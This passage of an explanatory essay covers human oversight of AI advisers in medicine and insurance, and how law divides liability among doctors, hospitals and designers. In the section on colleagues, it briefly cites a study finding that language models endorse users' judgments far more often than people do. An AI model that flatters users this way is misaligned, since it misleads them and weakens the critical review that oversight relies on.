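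The hospital would have to follow the patients it sent home as well as those it kept. It would also need to know which version of the system had produced each estimate. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds. Suppliers also update their models, so "a system tested in spring may not behave the same way in autumn".

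Operators can also compare acceptance rates across doctors, shifts and kinds of patient. The rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully a doctor checks the advice. If a system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer accepts 95% of its advice, but so does one who rejects one case in 20 at random and catches only 5% of the errors. A change in the rate can be more informative. If the same doctors accept far more advice on busy nights than on quiet ones, and the patients are similar, they are probably checking less on the busy nights.

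An insurer's overall refusal rate can stay steady while refusals of one kind of care rise sharply. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined requests for care that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had to approve in advance. Between 2019 and 2022, the share it refused rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, but the refusal rate for nursing-home admissions rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. naviHealth's first full year of handling these admission requests was 2022. The company told the Subcommittee that nH Predict didn't decide admissions, and the report leaves open how much of the rise was due to technology and how much to human judgment.

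The report also describes a 2021 committee meeting at which managers learned how another automated tool had performed in early tests. Staff had handled cases faster and refused more of them. The minutes attributed the extra refusals to evidence the original reviewers had missed, and the committee tentatively approved the tool a month later. That explanation may be correct, but the tool might also have led staff to refuse care that patients needed. The committee could have checked by having doctors who didn't use the tool judge a sample of the same cases. A nurse reviewing one request at a time couldn't tell that the refusal rate had changed.

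### Testing reviewers and stopping the system

An operator can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff check. The second doctor who signs off 40 discharges a shift sees a real error about once every ten shifts. If the hospital added one fictitious bad discharge to each shift, about one case in 37 would be an error. After 100 shifts, the hospital would know fairly precisely what share of planted errors she catches.

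Planted errors might also keep the reviewer alert, because errors would no longer be rare. For the same reason, her score would overstate how well she would catch real errors if none were planted. Planted errors take up her time, and they must resemble the system's real mistakes, because a reviewer who catches every absurd dose may still miss a plausible one.

The organisation should both plant errors and audit real decisions, including those in which the doctor agreed with the system. Suppose doctors accept 9,500 of 10,000 recommendations and override the rest, and 1% of the accepted ones are wrong. An audit of overrides alone would miss all 95 of those errors. It would also discourage doctors from disagreeing with the system, as does requiring a written justification only for overrides.

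The operator should decide in advance when to stop using the system. For example, the hospital could stop showing the percentage if the number of heart attacks per 1,000 patients shown 10% went above 128 or below 72. If the 10% estimate were accurate, this would happen by chance less than once in 300 times. If the hospital sets the limit only after the results have shifted, managers with a full emergency department will have reasons to wait. Someone also needs the authority to switch the system off without asking whoever benefits from the time it saves.

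The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
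- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them.

Article 26 doesn't limit a reviewer's caseload or mention performance targets. A regulator could argue that a doctor with two minutes per patient lacks the necessary "support", but the hospital could reply that the law gives no number. Six months of logs may be too short a record to reveal a slow change. Like Articles 9 and 14, Article 26 doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems.

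### The people around the system

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) thinks that rules like the AI Act's focus too much on the relationship between one person and one machine. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who argue that people produce expertise by working together rather than possessing it individually. If so, a doctor's ability to oversee an AI system depends on relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected by the decisions.

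Banks worries that AI will weaken consultation between colleagues. A precise-looking score may make a doctor feel less need to ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. Someone used to such agreement may become less willing to hear a colleague's criticism. She wants developers to study how professionals work together as well as consulting individual experts.

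Banks argues this without an experiment and doesn't show that better relationships reduce errors, but the argument fits the chest-pain case well. If the doctor had mentioned the 10% to a colleague, she might have asked why he wasn't waiting for the second test. If the designer had spent a week in the department, someone might have noticed doctors reading 10% as good news. If anyone had told the patient, he could have asked to stay.

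Relationships also depend on what the operator allows. naviHealth's case managers talked constantly to patients, families and nursing homes. Lynch says she knew what they needed, but that this knowledge made little difference because of the target. A hospital that wants doctors to consult each other has to schedule enough of them that two are free at the same time. If it only names one doctor as the overseer, it risks creating another moral crumple zone.

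### Relying on the designer's tests

Operators can reply that they bought a system its designer had tested, and that they aren't equipped to retest it. This is a reasonable defence for a small clinic in its first month with a chest-pain adviser. The clinic can't inspect the model and has too few patients to check its calibration. If the designer's figures were false, the designer bears most of the blame.

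The defence is weaker for a large hospital that has used the system for two years, because by then it has its own results. The designer's tests also covered only the model, so they can't show how the hospital's doctors read the display at the end of a night shift, or what they do when managers want beds cleared. Only the hospital can test this, because it creates those conditions.

Small operators could share the work of monitoring the system by pooling their results, or they could require the designer, by contract, to do it for them. Under such a contract, each clinic would still have to report what happened to its patients, including the ones its doctors sent home.

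## How the law divides liability

A clinic and a designer can agree by contract on who monitors an AI adviser, but the family of the man with chest pain did not sign that contract. To get compensation, they need a legal claim against the doctor, the hospital or the designer. For a claim against the doctor, they normally have to prove that he was careless. They may not have to prove this about the designer, because in many countries the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries the product causes even if nobody was careless. The hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it can also be at fault itself.

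### Doctors and lawyers who rely on AI

Courts compare a doctor with a reasonably competent colleague. Under the English *Bolam* test (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that the practice must also have a logical basis. AI advice is one more piece of evidence under this test. Having followed the advice is no defence if a competent colleague would have spotted that it was wrong, and a doctor who rejects correct advice isn't negligent if such a colleague would have had good reason to do the same.

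The test gives doctors an incentive to reject a system's unusual recommendations. A doctor who follows such a recommendation and turns out to be wrong must justify departing from accepted practice, while one who ignores it and does what most colleagues would do has a good defence, even if the system was right. This protects patients from strange advice, but it also discourages doctors from using a system where it could add most to ordinary practice.

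Accepted practice doesn't help the chest-pain doctor much. Rapid protocols rely on a second troponin test, so the family could argue that no responsible body of emergency doctors would discharge a patient at 10% risk when that test was two hours away. If he found colleagues who do the same, the court would ask whether their practice was logical, and sending the man home instead of waiting two hours would be hard to defend.

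Courts have had an easier task with lawyers who file citations that an AI invented, because a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made reasonable checks, and checking whether a case exists takes only minutes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for relying on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025, many of them concerning people who had no lawyer.

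### When a signature isn't control

Many people who sign off AI advice can't check it so easily. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) carries the abstract of an article by the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, who argues that a signature shouldn't establish fault by itself. Using Spain and France as her examples, she proposes that courts ask whether the signer had real control and whether they used it. Real control has four conditions:

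- access to the relevant information;
- a working understanding of the system;
- a real possibility of contradicting it;
- effective power to intervene.

The lawyers in *Mata* met all four conditions, and so did the chest-pain doctor in the version where he had plenty of time. The doctor with two minutes per patient could read the display but may have had no real chance to act on it. naviHealth's case managers could recommend more days than the algorithm predicted. But if former employees are right that case managers could lose their jobs for missing the target, it is doubtful that they met the third condition.

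Silva Urdaneta thinks poor oversight alone isn't enough for liability. The family must also show that it caused the harm, which can be difficult when the patient might have died anyway. Suppose prompt treatment would have saved four of every ten men who died as this one did. A court that requires proof that treatment would probably have saved him would award nothing. Under the doctrine of *loss of chance*, which she thinks courts should apply where appropriate, a court could award 40% of the family's loss, or €200,000 if the loss was €500,000.

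She also denies that liability passes automatically to the hospital or the designer when the signer lacked control. A court must find out who controlled the relevant conditions. The hospital probably did if the doctor had no time, and the designer probably did if the warning was on a second screen. She thinks the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act could help a court decide what reasonable care required, but that breaching them wouldn't create liability by itself.

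This test is better than checking whose name is on a form, though it requires more evidence. A hospital can easily write a policy saying that doctors may overrule the system, so a court would need rotas, caseloads and records of what happened to doctors who did. The test addresses the risk that the human operator becomes what the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology calls a "liability sponge". After the 2018 Uber crash, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver.

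Who had control may matter less to the family than to the doctor. If the hospital must pay for its employees' negligence, the family can recover damages from it as long as at least one employee was negligent. If none was, the family must show that the hospital itself was negligent. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, addresses this by asking which safeguards were possible and which were reasonable. A compulsory two-hour wait seems to have been possible and reasonable.

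### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Where juries decide negligence cases, an AI's opinion can affect how jurors see the doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which members of the public acted as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and decided whether the radiologist was liable. Some read nothing about AI, some read that an AI had also missed the abnormality, and some read that an AI had found it.

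AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, gives the main figures from the experiment, in which 1,334 American participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 50.0% held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed it, and 72.9% did when the AI had found it. For the lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

When jurors learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. About the same share held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the bleed.

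Jurors seem to have given the error rate too much weight, though they were right to consider it. If half of an AI's positive findings are false, a scan it flags still has about an even chance of showing a bleed, which is more than enough to justify a second look. The chest-pain doctor's lawyer could use the same tactic by telling the jury that nine in ten patients with this estimate aren't having a heart attack. The jury might find that reassuring for the same reason the doctor did, unless someone explained how much worse it is to miss a heart attack than to wait for a test.

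How radiologists work with AI also affects how much people blame them for errors. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 participants. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist who had reviewed a scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and still got it wrong. The researchers didn't test why, according to Penn State. A second review may suggest diligence, but a hospital that added one only to impress juries could reduce its doctors' liability without preventing any errors.

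Both experiments used written cases. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, which might make the effects larger or smaller.

### Designers under the new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier to sue designers. It replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud. It treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

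The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The old rules still cover an AI adviser that was on sale before then. But if an update or the system's continuous learning changes the adviser substantially, the new version counts as a new product.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider how the designer presents the product, who its users are and how they will foreseeably use it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by lack of concentration. Warnings count as part of the presentation, but they can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

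The chest-pain family could still lose against the designer under these rules. The display was accurate, and it was meant for doctors, who should recognise a one-in-ten chance of a heart attack as serious. Pointing to a rival display that showed the threshold wouldn't be enough, because a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The family's case would be much stronger if the designer knew from testing that doctors often misread the percentage, because the misreading would then be clearly foreseeable. It would be stronger still if the warning was on a second screen that doctors rarely opened.

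If the court did find the adviser defective, the designer would have few ways to pass the loss to others.

| The designer's argument | Effect on what it owes the family |
|---|---|
| The doctor was careless too | None |
| The hospital agreed to take all the risk | None |
| The patient was careless too | May reduce it or remove it |
| Science could not have revealed the defect at the time | Removes it, unless national law says otherwise |

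As the first row shows, an informed doctor's acceptance doesn't shift the loss to the doctor as far as the patient is concerned. The designer may still be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or the hospital under national law. The third row matters for the man who consulted an app at home, because he was both the user and the injured person. If the app was defective but he ignored a clear instruction to go to hospital, a court could reduce his compensation.

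The directive also deals with the responsibility gap that Matthias described. Lawmakers stated that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. If the self-updating adviser started to show 2% for patients whose risk was 10%, the family could be entitled to compensation from the designer even if nobody was at fault. But the designer could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

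A patient can't usually inspect an AI system, so the directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can make the designer disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the designer refuses, if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely. The designer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

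Disclosure helps only if the defendant has the evidence. As Piernot points out, the hospital, the software supplier, the cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model may each hold a different part of the record. If the supplier built the adviser on another company's defective model, the family could sue both companies for the full amount but could recover it only once.

A hospital can also become a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's system without the maker's authorisation and puts the result into service. Adjusting a discharge cut-off within the range the designer planned for probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but retraining a model for adults to assess children might.

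The directive's largest limitation is the kind of harm it covers. Claimants can recover for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy alone. A small-business owner who lost a loan because of a faulty credit score would have no claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand can be liable without fault for physical harm, but not for a customer's purely financial loss.

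### The directive that the EU dropped

The new directive covers manufacturers, importers and others who supply products. A patient who wants to sue a hospital for using a sound product badly must rely on national law and usually has to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the proposal would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm.

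The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. A European Parliament committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The argument resumed a year later. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want new liability rules for AI companies. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovation. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act is enough.

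The AI Act doesn't really replace the withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive, because it lets regulators fine a company but the fine doesn't compensate a patient. The Product Liability Directive already treats AI as a product, which weakens the phone-charger comparison. The withdrawn proposal would have mattered more when the system worked as designed but the hospital used it carelessly.

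### Warnings in American law

American courts also separate a product's design from its warnings. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a warning that leaves a significant risk generally can't replace a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. This resembles the safety engineers' rule that a guard comes before a label. In the chest-pain case, the family would have to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as a display that shows the threshold, and show that it would probably have prevented the discharge.

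Under the *learned-intermediary doctrine*, a drug maker that gives doctors an adequate warning generally doesn't have to warn patients directly, because doctors are expected to use the information on their patients' behalf. Courts developed the rule for prescription drugs and have extended it to medical devices. If they applied it to the chest-pain adviser, the designer could argue that it told the doctor about the 10% risk and the missing test. That would be a good defense against a claim of inadequate warning, but not against the claim that the display's design was unsafe. The doctrine also wouldn't protect the designer of an app that advises patients at home, because no doctor receives the warning on the patient's behalf.

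In January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 removed another possible defence. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The law will probably matter more for AI agents than for AI advisers. The designer of the chest-pain system, for example, would blame the doctor rather than the AI, which AB 316 allows.

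### Terms of use and the FDA

Designers often use their terms to make users responsible for checking output. In 2025, OpenAI's terms required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. They also prohibited using output about a person to make important medical, lending or similar decisions about them. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review output in fields such as law and healthcare before it reached consumers.

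Contract terms that tell users to check all of an AI system's advice can help its designer in a dispute with a hospital that ignored them. They have much less effect on patients, who didn't agree to them, and in the EU no contract can limit what the maker of a defective product owes an injured person. The terms could even be used against the designer, because they show that it expected errors, and a court might then ask what it did to make checking possible.

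American medical regulation asks something similar. Software that helps doctors make decisions can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports health professionals' decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
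- it lets them review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. It had expected exempt software to offer more than one option. It now says it generally won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

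The chest-pain adviser would probably remain a regulated device. If it analysed the heart tracing itself, it would fail the first condition. It might also fail the fourth, because a doctor can't easily see how a model turns dozens of inputs into 10%, especially in an emergency. The fourth condition is weak because it requires only an opportunity to check. Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment could read the system's sources and were still misled by some of its wrong answers. The designer of software not covered by the FDA's rules can still face a liability claim if a patient is harmed.

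### A jury divides the blame

An American jury recently had to divide responsibility between a company that designed an automated system and the person using it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down for it, and drove through a junction at about 62 miles an hour. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside a parked car.

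In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla must pay $42.6 million in compensation (its 33% share of about $129 million) and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page, last updated in July, lists the case as pending.

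The victims argued that Tesla should have built three limits into the car: software to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) adds that their lawyers also criticised the name "Autopilot" for overstating what the car could do.

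Business groups defend Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. In their view, the three limits weren't standard in the industry, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane might have made cars stop for no reason and caused other crashes. They also warn that companies will stop offering new safety features if they must pay when reckless people misuse them.

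False braking is a fair objection, since a hard limit can do harm too, but it doesn't apply to restricting Autopilot to suitable roads. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a Cadillac with a driver-assistance system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to watch the driver. Such limits were therefore possible in 2019, though they may have been unusual. It is less certain that they would have prevented this crash, because a driver with his foot on the accelerator can still run a stop sign after the assistance switches off. The victims presumably answered that McGee wouldn't have looked for his phone if he had known he was driving the car himself.

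The result depended heavily on who was suing. According to Marquette's analysis, a driver who was 67% responsible for his own injuries would have received nothing from Tesla in most states. The bystanders received Tesla's whole share of the damages because they had done nothing wrong. The chest-pain patient is like the bystanders, and the man with the app is more like the driver.

European law would have divided the loss differently. If a court found the car defective under the new directive, McGee's carelessness wouldn't reduce what Tesla owed the victims. Tesla could be liable for the full $129 million in compensation, less anything McGee had already paid, and would have to seek McGee's share from him.

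Autopilot steered the car, whereas the chest-pain adviser only showed information for the doctor to consider before he acted. The doctor also made a deliberate choice, while McGee was distracted for a few seconds. A jury might therefore assign more than 67% of the responsibility to the doctor. But the case shows that an American jury can hold a user mainly responsible and still make the designer pay damages for leaving out a limit.

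### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Juries assign these percentages after looking at what each party did. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed instead placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The aim is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, regardless of how much blame each person deserves.

Suppose users of an AI adviser wrongly accept its advice 100 times a year, and each mistake costs 10,000. The total harm is 1 million a year. The table shows what each of three available safeguards would achieve by itself.

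| Safeguard | Cost | Mistakes prevented | Harm avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check by the designer | 200,000 | 60 | 600,000 | +400,000 |
| A second reader at the hospital | 400,000 | 70 | 700,000 | +300,000 |
| Extra care by users | 900,000 | 50 | 500,000 | −400,000 |

The second reader prevents the most mistakes, but the designer's check does more good for its cost. If the designer had to pay for all the harm, it would add the check, because spending 200,000 would save it 600,000. Mistakes and prevention would then cost 600,000 in total. If the hospital had to pay, it would hire the second reader, and the total would be 700,000. If users had to pay, they would do nothing to prevent mistakes, because avoiding 500,000 of harm would cost them 900,000, and the total would stay at 1 million.

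The parties can sometimes correct a bad rule by bargaining. A hospital liable for all the harm would save money by buying the check from the designer for less than 300,000 instead of hiring the second reader. The designer would profit at any price above 200,000, so they could agree on a price between the two. Thousands of individual doctors or patients would find it much harder to negotiate with a designer.

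A second safeguard is sometimes worth adding. If the second reader caught 70% of the 40 mistakes that got past the check, she would prevent another 28. At 10,000 per mistake, that would avoid 280,000 of harm, which is less than the 400,000 it would cost to hire her. If each mistake cost 20,000, she would avoid 560,000, and the hospital should hire her as well. When mistakes are very costly, a rule that makes only the cheapest preventer liable could leave the hospital with too little reason to act.

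The principle also doesn't settle who should bear the harm that remains. Under a negligence rule, a designer that added the check would have taken reasonable care, so it would owe the 40 remaining victims nothing. If the designer had to pay for every mistake, it would still add the check and would also compensate the 40. The Product Liability Directive falls between these rules. The designer must pay even if no one proves it was careless, but only if the product was defective, and a good check might persuade a court that it wasn't.

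Courts seldom have figures like these. The designer knows what a check would cost, and the hospital knows how many mistakes its doctors make, but each has a reason to withhold that information if it would create liability. Rules that require companies to keep and disclose logs can therefore matter as much as rules about who pays.

The principle also doesn't excuse the chest-pain doctor. Extra care is burdensome in the example because every user would have to be more careful with every piece of advice, including correct advice. But if he wasn't rushed that night, ordering the second test would have taken him almost no effort. A court judging only that decision can reasonably find him negligent, even though a legislature considering thousands of similar decisions can reasonably place most of the cost on the designer.
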